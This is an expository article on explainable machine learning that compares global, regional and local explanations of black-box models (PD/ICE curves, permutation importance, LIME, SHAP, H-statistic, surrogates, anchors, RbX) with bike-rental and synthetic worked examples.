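# Global, Local and Regional Explanations of Black-Box Machine-Learning Models

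## What do global, local and regional explanations each explain?

A black-box model is a predictive model whose workings are too complex for a person to understand or are kept secret by its owner. Neural networks are the usual example, and random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, are another. Anyone with access to such a model can still give it inputs and see the outputs, and researchers in explainable AI use these to build simpler descriptions, or explanations, of what the model does. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over its whole input space. A regional explanation describes its behaviour on a stated part of the data, such as all working days or all patients over 60, and a local explanation gives the reasons for a single prediction.

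Most technical work on regional explanations concerns tables of data, in which each row is one instance and each column is a feature (an input variable such as temperature or age).

### One bike-rental model at three scopes

A common test case in this literature is a public record of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., covering 17,379 hours in 2011 and 2012. In *Effector*, a paper on the software package of that name, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict hourly rentals from 11 features, including the hour, the temperature and whether the day is a working day. Its typical error on unseen data is about 54 rentals, while the hourly counts have a standard deviation of 181.

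A global explanation of this network is that the hour of day matters most. Averaged over all days, the curve of predicted rentals against the hour has a spread of 122 rentals, more than the curve for any other feature. A regional explanation is that the network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on non-working days. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), a separate analysis of hourly rentals, shows much the same pattern, with rush-hour peaks that are sharper on working days and disappear on non-working days. A local explanation would account for the prediction for a single hour, such as 8 a.m. on a wet Tuesday. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, gives an example for a bike-sharing model: ridership would have been 10% higher without the rain.

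The three scopes can also give different answers to the same question. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, used a random forest that predicts daily, not hourly, rentals. They raised each day's temperature by 5 °C, kept every other feature fixed and recorded the change in the prediction.

| Scope | Days covered | Change in predicted daily rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All days in the analysis | +307 |
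| Regional | Days up to about 16 °C | +728 |
| Regional | Days above about 16 °C | −196 |
| Local | One day at 8 °C | +2,699 |

All four numbers correctly describe the same forest. The local one is extreme because Löwe and colleagues chose the day with the largest effect in the data. That day belongs to the cool region, but its effect is far from the region's average of 728, so a regional figure can still be a poor guide to a single case. On the whole, the split does help, reducing the standard deviation of the single-day effects from 611 over all days to 437 and 355 within the two groups.

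### A common definition

One definition can cover all three scopes. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, state it for a black box *f* with input space *X*. Let *g* be a candidate explanation from some class of readable models, such as short rule lists or small decision trees. Let *L*(*g*, *f*, *A*) be the error that *g* makes in imitating *f* on a set of inputs *A*, and let Ω(*g*) be the complexity of *g*. Then *g* explains *f* on *A* if

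$$L(g,f,A)\;\le\;\inf_{g'}L(g',f,A)+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Omega(g)\le\kappa .$$

In words, no other model in the class does better by more than a small tolerance ε, and the complexity stays below a limit κ. For a global explanation, *A* is the whole input space, or the part of it where people intend to use the model. For a local explanation, *A* is a ball of some radius around one instance. Fossemò and colleagues cover only these two cases, but the regional case follows directly if *A* is a subset with a description, such as "working day = yes".

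The condition on error is relative to the other models in the class, so the best model qualifies even if it approximates *f* badly. An explanation should therefore be reported with its actual error.

Three quantities follow from the definition: fidelity, simplicity and generality. Fidelity is how closely *g* reproduces the output of *f* on *A*. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) separates it from accuracy, which compares a model's output with the true outcome. An explanation that closely imitates a bad model has high fidelity but low accuracy. Simplicity is how little a reader must take in. Researchers usually approximate it by size, such as the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula. Generality, or coverage, is the share of inputs that fall in *A*.

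These quantities pull against each other, and for a set of regions the trade has a simple form. Suppose regions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on divide up the whole input space, *P*(*A*ₖ) is the share of inputs in region *k*, and *L* is an average error. Then

$$\sum_k P(A_k)\,\min_{g}L(g,f,A_k)\;\le\;\min_{g}L(g,f,X),$$

because every region could simply keep the global explanation and do no worse. Splitting therefore never lowers the best attainable fidelity overall, although one awkward region may still have a larger error than the global average. The cost is in simplicity, since the reader now has several explanations to learn, each with lower generality than the one it replaced. Together they still cover everything.

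For the bike network, Gkolemis and colleagues measure an explanation's fidelity as the share of the variance in the network's predictions that it reproduces. One global curve per feature reproduces 70.3%. Splitting the curves for hour and temperature by region raises this to 90.2%, and nearly all of the gain comes from splitting the hour curve. The reader then has four hour curves to read instead of one, for cooler non-working days, warmer non-working days, working days in the first year, and working days in the second year.

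In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat global and local explanations as two ends of a scale, with global explanations the most concise and local ones the most faithful. The user sets an expected number of groups. One group yields a global explanation, and as many groups as there are instances yields local ones. Error is measured as the distance between a group's explanation and the local explanations of its members, whereas the measure above uses the distance from the model's output. A group can therefore score well even if its members' local explanations are poor.

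### The tools

Regional methods mostly reuse tools that researchers built for the other two scopes.

**Partial dependence and individual conditional expectation.** Take one record from the bike data, keep its weather and date as they are, and run the model with the hour set to 0, then 1, and so on up to 23. The resulting curve is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced. The average of the ICE curves over all records is the older partial dependence (PD) curve, due to the statistician Jerome Friedman. For feature *j*, a value *v* and the other features $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ of record *i*,

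$$\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(v)=f\big(v,\,x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),\qquad \mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(v).$$

An ICE curve is local and a PD curve is global. Averaging only the ICE curves of the records in a region gives a regional PD curve, like those for working and non-working days. The spread of the ICE curves around their average is the heterogeneity of the feature's effect. If the features do not interact, meaning that the effect of one never depends on the value of another, the ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. The 2,699 extra rentals for a warmer day are the difference between two points on that day's ICE curve.

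**Permutation importance.** This tool gives one number per feature. Shuffle the values of feature *j* among the records, so that each record receives some other record's value, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f(x^{(\pi(i))}_j,\,x^{(i)}_{-j})\big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f(x^{(i)})\big).$$

Here *y* is the true outcome, ℓ the loss for a wrong prediction and π the shuffle. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) distinguishes it from deleting the feature, training a second model and comparing the two models. Retraining measures how much the training algorithm needs the feature, while shuffling measures how much one finished model relies on it, which is what matters when the model is already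 in use. A ranking by permutation importance does not reproduce predictions, so the definition of fidelity above does not apply to it directly.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, which fits a small linear model around one instance *x*. The method first rewrites the instance in readable parts, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies *z* by removing parts at random, obtains the black box's output for each copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to *x*. The explanation is the linear model *g* that best fits these outputs:

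$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

In this formula, *z′* lists the parts that remain in the copy, *D* is a distance, and Ω caps the number of parts with a non-zero weight. The reader sees a handful of parts, each with a weight for or against the prediction. The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. The neighbourhood has no edge because a copy's weight in the fit only fades with distance, and the explanation does not state where it stops holding. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that fidelity near one instance does not imply fidelity elsewhere, and that a model that is highly non-linear even close to *x* may have no faithful linear explanation there.

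**Shapley values.** These come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a prediction among features, under the name SHAP. Let *F* be the set of features and *v*(*S*) the model's expected prediction given only the instance's values for the features in *S*. The attribution of feature *i*, meaning its score for contributing to the prediction, is

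$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

In an invented example with two features, a model predicts 480 rentals for 8 a.m. on a working day, compared with 200 on average. Its average prediction is 350 for 8 a.m. on any day and 210 for any hour of a working day. Adding the hour first raises the prediction by 150, from 200 to 350. Adding it second raises the prediction by 270, from 210 to 480. The hour's Shapley value is the mean of these two increases, 210. The working day adds 10 if it comes first and 130 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 70. The two values add up to 280, the difference between this prediction and the average.

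Lundberg and Lee call that exact sum local accuracy. They prove that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values combine it with two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it at least as much. With 11 features, the formula runs over 1,024 subsets for each feature, so in practice programs sample to reduce computation. They also commonly fill in the absent features as if these were independent of the known ones, although temperature and season are not independent of each other.

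### How the third category got its name

Analysts studied subsets of data long before anyone treated this as a kind of explanation. Britton proposed "regional explanations" in 2019, partly to group scattered earlier work under one heading and partly to introduce VINE, a method that groups instances with similar ICE curves. Britton argued that global explanations give up fidelity for simplicity, and that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading local explanations for 10 random records out of 100,000.

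Britton gives two criteria for regional explanations. The first requires an algorithm to find a region of the data where many points share a common behaviour in the model, and to give a short description of that region, such as "working days". The second requires a description of the shared behaviour, which could be "two commuting peaks". Britton's definition asks for at least one of the two, so it is broad. Anchors, for example, produces rules under which a prediction almost always stays the same. It describes regions clearly but reports only a single predicted value for each. A regional explanation in the full sense meets both criteria.

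The alternative term "cohort" is slightly older. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020), a review, traces "cohort-specific interpretability" to 2018 work by Ahmad and colleagues. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, lists local, cohort and global as the three main scopes and defines a cohort as a subgroup of the data or a subspace of the model's decision space. Meng and colleagues use "cohort explanation" and "regional explanation" interchangeably, and Löwe and colleagues mention "semi-global" as another synonym.

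The healthcare review also questions whether a third category is necessary. It describes a subgroup explanation as a global explanation if the subgroup is treated as its own population, or as a set of local explanations if individual predictions are grouped together. This is correct as far as calculation goes, since a regional PD curve is an ordinary PD curve computed on fewer records. But neither description covers how to find the subgroup's boundary, which is the subject of Britton's first criterion.

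### Hand-picked subsets and neighbourhoods

Regional explanations also differ from two similar methods in how the border is chosen. In the first, a user picks the subset by hand. Many visual tools let an analyst select a slice of the data and inspect the model's behaviour there, and *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stando and Biecek, 2023) averages SHAP values within groups fixed in advance. Britton finds such tools useful but counts them as meeting only the second criterion, because the model may not treat the chosen group as a group. For example, an analyst who selects working days will get the same curve as an algorithm would, but one who selects the month of March will get an average of commuting days and leisure days. The hand-picked group is still the right one for some purposes. An auditor who must report how a credit model treats women over 60 needs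 results for exactly that group.

In a comparison of software packages as of July 2026, Gkolemis and colleagues list DALEX as offering regional PD curves only for user-defined groups. The SHAP library finds groups automatically, but uses them for feature-importance bar charts, not effect curves.

An explanation based on a region drawn around one instance is still local. LIME's weighted neighbourhood is one example, but others are harder to recognise from their terminology. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) uses "cohort" for the set of subjects similar to one target subject on chosen features. The cohort becomes smaller as more features are compared, and may shrink to the target alone. The resulting scores explain the target's outcome, and a different target has different cohorts, even if the two subjects are near neighbours. By contrast, a region such as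 "working days" stays the same whichever instance is being explained, and a reader can check from its description whether a new case falls inside. Work described as "regional" can also produce local explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) uses global methods to obtain more accurate attributions for individual predictions.

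## What does a global summary lose?

A global curve is an average over many instances, so effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the daily bike-rental forest, for example, the average gain from a warmer day hides a loss on days that are already warm. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call it aggregation bias when a feature's average effect poorly represents its effect in many individual cases. This usually happens because features interact, so the average mixes cases that have little in common. Herbinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about biased training data, because a model may learn the bias while the average curve hides it.

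### A feature with a flat curve

In an extreme case, the cancellation is complete. Herbinger and colleagues use an example with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Without the random noise that they add to the outcomes, the function is

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,3X_1+X_3 & \text{if } X_3>0,\\ -3X_1+X_3 & \text{if } X_3\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Raising *X*₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3 in half of all cases and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half. The partial dependence (PD) curve averages the two:

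$$\mathrm{PD}_1(v)=\tfrac12(3v)+\tfrac12(-3v)+\mathbb{E}[X_3]=0 .$$

The curve for *X*₁ is a flat line, like the curve for *X*₂, which plays no part in the function. Someone who saw only the PD curves would conclude that neither feature matters. The individual (ICE) curves for *X*₁ show that it does matter, since half rise steeply and half fall steeply.

The same thing happens with a trained model. Herbinger and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 500 noisy samples from this function, and it explained 94% of the variance in new outcomes. Its PD curve for *X*₁ was nearly horizontal. Their splitting algorithm divided the data at *X*₃ ≈ 0, which removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in the effect of *X*₁.

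Other global summaries keep some of what the PD curve loses. With squared error as the loss, the permutation importance of *X*₁ in this example is 6, close to the 6.67 for *X*₃, while *X*₂ scores 0. This shows that *X*₁ matters, but not that its effect changes sign. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) fits a separate linear model in each cell of the input space. It scores a feature globally by averaging the absolute values of its slopes, because signed slopes could cancel and make an important feature look irrelevant. In the example, this gives *X*₁ a score of 3 instead of 0, but again does not show the direction of its effect.

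### Main effects and interactions

The functional decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA or the Hoeffding decomposition, makes it possible to calculate the loss exactly. It writes any model as a constant, plus one function for each feature, plus one for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

For independent features, the constant *f*₀ is the average prediction, and the main effect *fⱼ* is the PD curve of feature *j* minus that constant. The pair term *fⱼₖ* is the joint effect of features *j* and *k* minus the constant and their two main effects. Terms for larger groups are defined the same way. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of *f*.

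An additive summary keeps only the constant and the one-feature functions. The best fidelity it can reach, as a share of the variance in the model's output, is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(f_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

which equals 100% only if every interaction term is zero.

In the example, a feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3. The decomposition has only two non-zero terms. One is the main effect of *X*₃, with variance 1/3. The other is the interaction ±3*X*₁, where the sign is that of *X*₃, with variance 9 × 1/3 = 3. The total variance is 10/3, so the best additive summary, made of one-feature curves, has a fidelity of (1/3) ÷ (10/3) = 10%.

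Where *X*₃ is positive, the model is 3*X*₁ + *X*₃, and elsewhere it is −3*X*₁ + *X*₃. Both formulas are additive, so describing the two halves separately raises fidelity to 100% but requires one extra set of curves.

Real features are rarely independent, so the decomposition needs a more general version, which requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. Bénard (2025) explains in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* that this constraint removes an interaction term whenever simpler terms can represent the same effect.

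In a second version of the example, Herbinger and colleagues set *X*₁ equal to *X*₃ plus noise with a variance of 0.0625. The two features now usually have the same sign, so the interaction is close to 3|*X*₁|, a function of one feature. The formula for *f* is unchanged, but the additive summary 3|*X*₁| + *X*₃ reproduces about 91% of its variance on such data. The PD curves together reproduce only about 20%. The curve for *X*₁ is still flat, because it averages over combinations of *X*₁ and *X*₃ that almost never occur. Another additive summary may therefore fit well even when the PD curves fit poorly.

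### The H-statistic as a warning

A reader who has only a global curve needs some way to tell whether it hides anything. Friedman and Popescu proposed the H-statistic for this in 2008. For feature *j*, it compares the model with the sum of two parts, one that depends only on feature *j* and one that depends only on the other features:

$$H_j^2=\frac{\sum_i\big[f(x^{(i)})-\mathrm{PD}_j(x^{(i)}_j)-\mathrm{PD}_{-j}(x^{(i)}_{-j})\big]^2}{\sum_i f(x^{(i)})^2}.$$

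All functions in this formula are shifted to mean zero, and PD₋ⱼ is the average prediction as feature *j* varies and the others keep their values. If feature *j* interacts with no other feature, the two parts add up to the model and *H* is zero. In the independent version of the example, *H*² is 0.9 for *X*₁ and *X*₃ and 0 for *X*₂, so it distinguishes the misleading flat curve from the accurate one.

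Herbinger and colleagues and the review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) both point out that no agreed value separates a weak interaction from a strong one. The review adds that no significance test for *H* works for every type of model, because the existing procedure requires refitting the model without the interactions in question. Herbinger and colleagues offer a partial remedy for their own measure of heterogeneity, but only someone who can retrain the model can use it. They shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and record how much heterogeneity appears by chance, which gives a benchmark for the real model.

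A low *H*² can also be falsely reassuring, because its denominator is the variance of the whole model. If the example had an extra term 30*X*₂, the total variance would rise to about 303 and *H*² for *X*₁ would fall to 1%, but the PD curve for *X*₁ would be as misleading as before.

A version of the statistic for pairs has the opposite problem. It divides by the variance of the two features' joint PD surface, which is close to zero if neither feature has much effect. The result is a ratio of two small errors and can take almost any value. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this on simulated data with a single true interaction, between *x*₁ and *x*₂. The statistic gave high scores to many pairs of noise features, and most of these scores disappeared without the division. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable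 Importance Measure* (2018) uses a different type of model on data from the same formula. There, the two highest-ranked pairs contained only irrelevant features, and the statistic did not pick out the true pair.

Correlated features cause further errors. Since the H-statistic is built from PD functions, it depends on predictions for unrealistic inputs. Britton gives the example of health records, where a PD curve for height would include predictions for children who are six feet tall. No such children appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be outlandish. In the 2021 simulations, making *x*₄ and *x*₅ correlated produced a moderate interaction score between them, although their true effects are additive, and removing the division did not fix this. The survival-analysis review also notes that *H* can exceed 1, so it cannot always be read as a share. A high score is a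 good reason to look at the ICE curves, but they are worth checking even when the score is low.

### Surrogates are either small or faithful

A global surrogate is a readable model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes. Common choices are a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives a fixed output at each end point (leaf), and a rule list, in which the first matching rule determines the output. Both can represent interactions, so the example's 10% limit does not apply to them, but their size is a problem.

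A tree with fixed outputs must use steps to approximate the slopes in the example. The figures below are for trees that first split at *X*₃ = 0 and then divide each half into equal rectangles.

| Surrogate | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with a fixed output in each leaf | 2 | 7.5% |
| Same | 4 | 75% |
| Same | 8 | 92% |
| Same | 16 | 96% |
| Same | 64 | 99% |
| Tree with a linear formula in each leaf | 2 | 100% |

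This function has only two relevant features, and each additional one would multiply the number of leaves needed for a given fidelity. Visani and colleagues avoid fixed outputs for this reason, and because a leaf with a fixed output doesn't show the effect of any feature within it. A single large tree can always reproduce a forest of decision trees with perfect fidelity by combining all their splits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys ways to compress models without changing their behaviour, but even the smallest exact tree may be far too large to read.

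*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods for approximating random forests on 67 public datasets and 11 simulations, with the size of the surrogates limited where the method allowed it. SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets with a numerical outcome. It builds a small tree with an additive model in each leaf, so the most faithful global surrogate here was in effect a set of regional explanations. The paper measures SLIM's size by the number of splits, which leaves out the coefficients that a reader must also take in.

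A single linear formula was among the three closest methods on 14 of the 28 datasets, but it beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear formula where it does about as well, because one set of coefficients is easier to read than several. But their main comparisons use ranks, so even the best of the 12 approximations may be poor.

The results for very small and very large trees only partly confirm the trade-off, because a large surrogate is not necessarily faithful to the forest. In the numerical simulations, one method produced trees with three or four splits, and their agreement with the forest was generally low. But another method, which picks the most typical tree from the forest, produced a tree with 671 splits in one simulation and had the lowest agreement of all.

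A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. In a simulation where the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, the surrogate that imitated the forest most accurately used a rather different set of features. This can easily happen when features are correlated. For example, a surrogate for a bike-rental model could rely on the season where the model relies on temperature, and still predict almost the same numbers. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore advise against assuming, from accurate predictions alone, that a surrogate makes decisions the way the forest does. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, also warns that a global surrogate may smooth over differences between distinct regimes, and recommends marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

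### When a global summary is enough

If a model's interactions are weak, one curve per feature covers every case with little loss, and dividing the data would only add more curves to read. How often this happens varies widely. Two 2026 papers by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues measure how much of a model's output one-feature terms can reproduce. The first three rows below come from *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, and the others from *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*.

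| Task | Model | Variance reproduced by one-feature terms |
|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold, from census data | Neural network | 94% |
| California house prices | Neural network | 88% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | Boosted trees | 86% |
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | Classifier | about 100% |
| Handwritten digits in black and white | Neural network | 54% |
| Outcome of Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 45% |
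| Winner of Dota 2 matches | Neural network | 36% |
| Type of poker hand | Transformer | 0.3% |

The poker result makes sense because a pair or a flush is a relation between cards, and a single card carries almost no information about it. In the mushroom data, by contrast, individual features such as odour are decisive. The first three rows may be somewhat favourable to additive summaries, because the team decided separately for each model whether to add pair terms and left them out in these cases.

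Adding pair terms can also increase fidelity, without dividing the data. A generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M, has one function for each feature and one for each selected pair of features. The reader sees each feature's function as a curve and each pair's function as a heat map. In the three-feature example, a single heat map of *X*₁ and *X*₃ raises fidelity from 10% to 100%, as the split does.

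Ferrere and colleagues reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance in seven further models when they included pair terms. The 99%, for a neural network that predicts diabetes, deserves little weight because the method could choose from 741 candidate terms for only 768 records, and the team measured the fit on the whole dataset. Other figures probably understate what pair terms can do. The same method recovered only 89% of the variance for a GA²M trained on the California house prices, although that model has no terms involving more than two features. It recovered 86% for boosted trees on the same data, so much of the missing 14% may come from the method rather than from interactions among three or more features.

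For bike rentals, pair terms reproduced 91% of the variance in the team's neural network, and regional curves reproduced about the same share in the network that Gkolemis and colleagues studied. The comparison is only rough because the two networks use different features.

Whether a heat map or a set of regions is easier to read depends on the interaction. Take a model that multiplies two independent features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One heat map shows this exactly, while splitting the data by *X*₂ gives a fidelity of 75% with two halves and 94% with four equal strips. Regions work better when three features interact. The effect of the hour on bike rentals depends on both the working day and the year. Two successive splits can express this, but a pair term cannot. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, and 11 features already give 55. For the digit images,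 Ferrere and colleagues raised the fidelity from 54% to 86% by adding interactions, but the resulting summary had 10,000 terms.

A GA²M can also replace the black box, and because the model is then its own explanation, no fidelity is lost. On the six datasets in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, GA²Ms with up to ten pair terms scored within 0.03 of boosted trees, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and did slightly better on two. Someone choosing a new model for a similar task can make this replacement, but an auditor who must explain a model already in use cannot.

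## What does the explanation of a single prediction leave unsaid?

A local explanation avoids the averaging that makes global curves misleading, but it usually comes without any indication of where it stops holding. In the three-feature example, the linear explanation 3*X*₁ + *X*₃ is exact for any instance with positive *X*₃, but elsewhere the slope for *X*₁ is −3. If a reader applies the explanation to every input, it makes no error in one half of the space and an error of 6*X*₁ in the other half. The mean squared error is then ½ × 36 × ⅓ = 6, while the variance of the function itself is only 10/3:

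$$R^2=1-\frac{6}{10/3}=-0.8.$$

*R*² is the share of the variance that a formula reproduces, and always predicting the average gives 0. The explanation is perfect for half of all cases, but its *R*² over all cases is below 0, so the average is a better guide to this function. The explanation lacks only the condition "if *X*₃ is positive", but neither LIME nor Shapley values supply one.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

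The user must choose LIME's kernel width σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME explains the instance *X*₁ = 0, *X*₂ = 0, *X*₃ = 0.2, draws its altered copies uniformly from the whole input space and works directly with the feature values. The correct slope for *X*₁ is 3, but with an unlimited number of copies LIME finds 3(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of the total weight on copies with positive *X*₃.

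| Kernel width σ | Weight on copies with positive *X*₃ | Slope found for *X*₁ | *R*² within the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.99 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.27 | 26% |
| 2 | 52% | 0.14 | 10% |

At the largest width, a reader would conclude that *X*₁ hardly matters. To know in advance that 0.5 is too wide, the user would need to know about the border at *X*₃ = 0, which the explanation should reveal. *Green LIME* (2025) notes more generally that a highly non-linear model needs a narrow kernel, but that a reasonable width is hard to specify without knowing the model's shape. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends describing the region where the explanation is valid and running the check shown in the last column of the table. The check exposes a poor fit, but it does not locate the border.

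A narrow kernel has its own drawback, because few random copies fall close to the instance. With three features and a width of 0.1, 5,000 copies give the fit as much information as about 10 equally weighted ones, compared with about 1,200 at a width of 0.5. Ten are enough for such a simple function, but with more features or a less regular model, the result can change from one run to the next.

*RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) ran LIME 1,000 times on one applicant's prediction from a small decision tree for credit risk. In 46 runs, LIME scored a feature that the tree does not use higher than one that it does. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already identified sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME. *Regional Explanations* adds that the usual sampling scheme ignores dependence between features, and that both LIME and Shapley values can fail to identify the features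 that matter locally.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many proposed variants of LIME, which change how it draws copies, how it weights them or which surrogate it fits. Replacing the linear model with a small tree would help in the example, since a tree can split at *X*₃ = 0. But *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) points out that the surrogate must be simple enough to read and still flexible enough to follow the black box's local decision boundary, so the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity also applies to local surrogates.

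### Neighbours with similar predictions

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, define neighbours by the model's output instead of the distance between inputs. For each new instance *x*\*, they fit a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the training records, using the weights

$$S_j\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\hat\phi(x_j)-\hat\phi(x^*)\big)^2}{\hat\sigma_\phi^2}\right),$$

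where φ̂ is the black box and σ̂² the variance of its predictions. Two records are close if the black box predicts similar outcomes for them, and the user has no width to choose. An extra data point pulls the linear model towards the black box's prediction for *x*\*. The linear model learns from the real outcomes and then makes the prediction itself, so it replaces the black box rather than explaining it.

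These local models had a mean squared error of 5.59 on data about the fuel economy of cars, compared with 5.25 for the black box and 10.81 for a single linear model of all cars. They also showed that the number of cylinders helps predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not the most efficient ones. The single linear model did not use the number of cylinders.

However, similar predictions can have different reasons. In the three-feature example, the points *X*₁ = 0.5, *X*₃ = 0.1 and *X*₁ = −0.6, *X*₃ = −0.2 both have an output of 1.6, which makes them the closest possible neighbours by this definition. Yet the slope for *X*₁ is +3 at one and −3 at the other. The neighbourhoods can also be wide. In the car data, a typical local model's weights were equivalent to using 141 of the 235 training cars.

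Craig and colleagues test which coefficients to trust by adding random noise to the fit, repeating it many times and recording how often each feature keeps a non-zero coefficient. For one car, five of the model's seven features remained in over 90% of the refits, but cylinders remained in only 75% and horsepower in 70%. The problem is greater with many features. In a gene-expression study, the median local model selected 94 of 17,322 genes, and typically only 15 of those passed the 90% mark. The weights *Sⱼ* stay fixed throughout, so these frequencies measure uncertainty about the features but not about the neighbourhood.

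Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, search for a neighbourhood around the instance where the model or the data behave in a stable way. They then measure each feature's importance across all linear models that perform nearly as well there as the best one. A single fit conceals the fact that several linear models may do equally well but rely on different features.

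### Anchors

An anchor, a rule under which a prediction almost always stays the same, has the definite edge that LIME's neighbourhood lacks. Two numbers describe an anchor *A* for a classifier *f* and an instance *x* that satisfies it:

$$\mathrm{precision}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\big),\qquad \mathrm{coverage}(A)=P(z\text{ satisfies }A).$$

*MAnchors* (2025) states the aim as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision exceeds a threshold, often 95%, with high probability. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when the three-feature function is positive, and the instance to explain has *X*₁ = 0.8 and *X*₃ = 0.5. The rule "*X*₃ > 0" covers half of all inputs, but its precision is only 58%. Adding "*X*₁ > 0" raises the precision to 100% and halves the coverage to 25%. Relaxing the second condition to "*X*₁ > −0.2" lowers the precision to exactly 95%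 and raises the coverage to 30%.

In practice, the search is less exact than its stated aim. Programs estimate precision from random samples. The original method, introduced in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for the shortest rule with high precision. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text does the same, because shorter rules tend to cover more. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) object in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that nothing limits the rule's length. The algorithm adds conditions until it reaches the precision threshold, which it can always do by fixing every feature, but the resulting rule then covers little more than the instance itself.

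Coverage also seems to depend on the model. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), anchors had relatively high coverage on decision trees and random forests. On LightGBM, a more complex ensemble of trees, rules from a competing method had higher coverage than anchors on every dataset where the two could be compared, though often with lower precision.

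### Polytopes and boxes

RbX, the region-based method of Lemhadri and colleagues, starts from the predictions instead of the features. The user chooses a range of predictions that count as close to the instance's own, for example 10 to 20 for a prediction of 13. The algorithm takes sample inputs whose predictions fall outside this range and moves each one straight towards the instance until its prediction reaches the edge of the range. At the edge point nearest the instance, it places a flat boundary that follows the model's slope, and it discards every point on or beyond the boundary. It repeats this step until no points remain or it reaches a set limit.

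The boundaries together form a polytope, a region with flat sides, around the instance. A feature's importance depends on its escape distance, how far that feature alone must change for the instance to leave the polytope. A feature that the model never uses has an infinite escape distance and therefore no importance, which LIME does not guarantee. In four simulated settings, RbX recovered the locally relevant features at least as well as LIME, SHAP and two simpler methods, and it made no mistakes in three of them.

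The polytope is still an approximation. In the credit-risk tree, one applicant classed as a bad risk had an escape distance of 2.5 points for an external risk score and 0.58 months for the time since the last credit inquiry. The tree reclassifies the applicant as a good risk if both features change by these amounts. Changing only one moves the applicant out of the polytope but does not change the classification, so an applicant who relied on the distances and improved only the risk score would be refused again.

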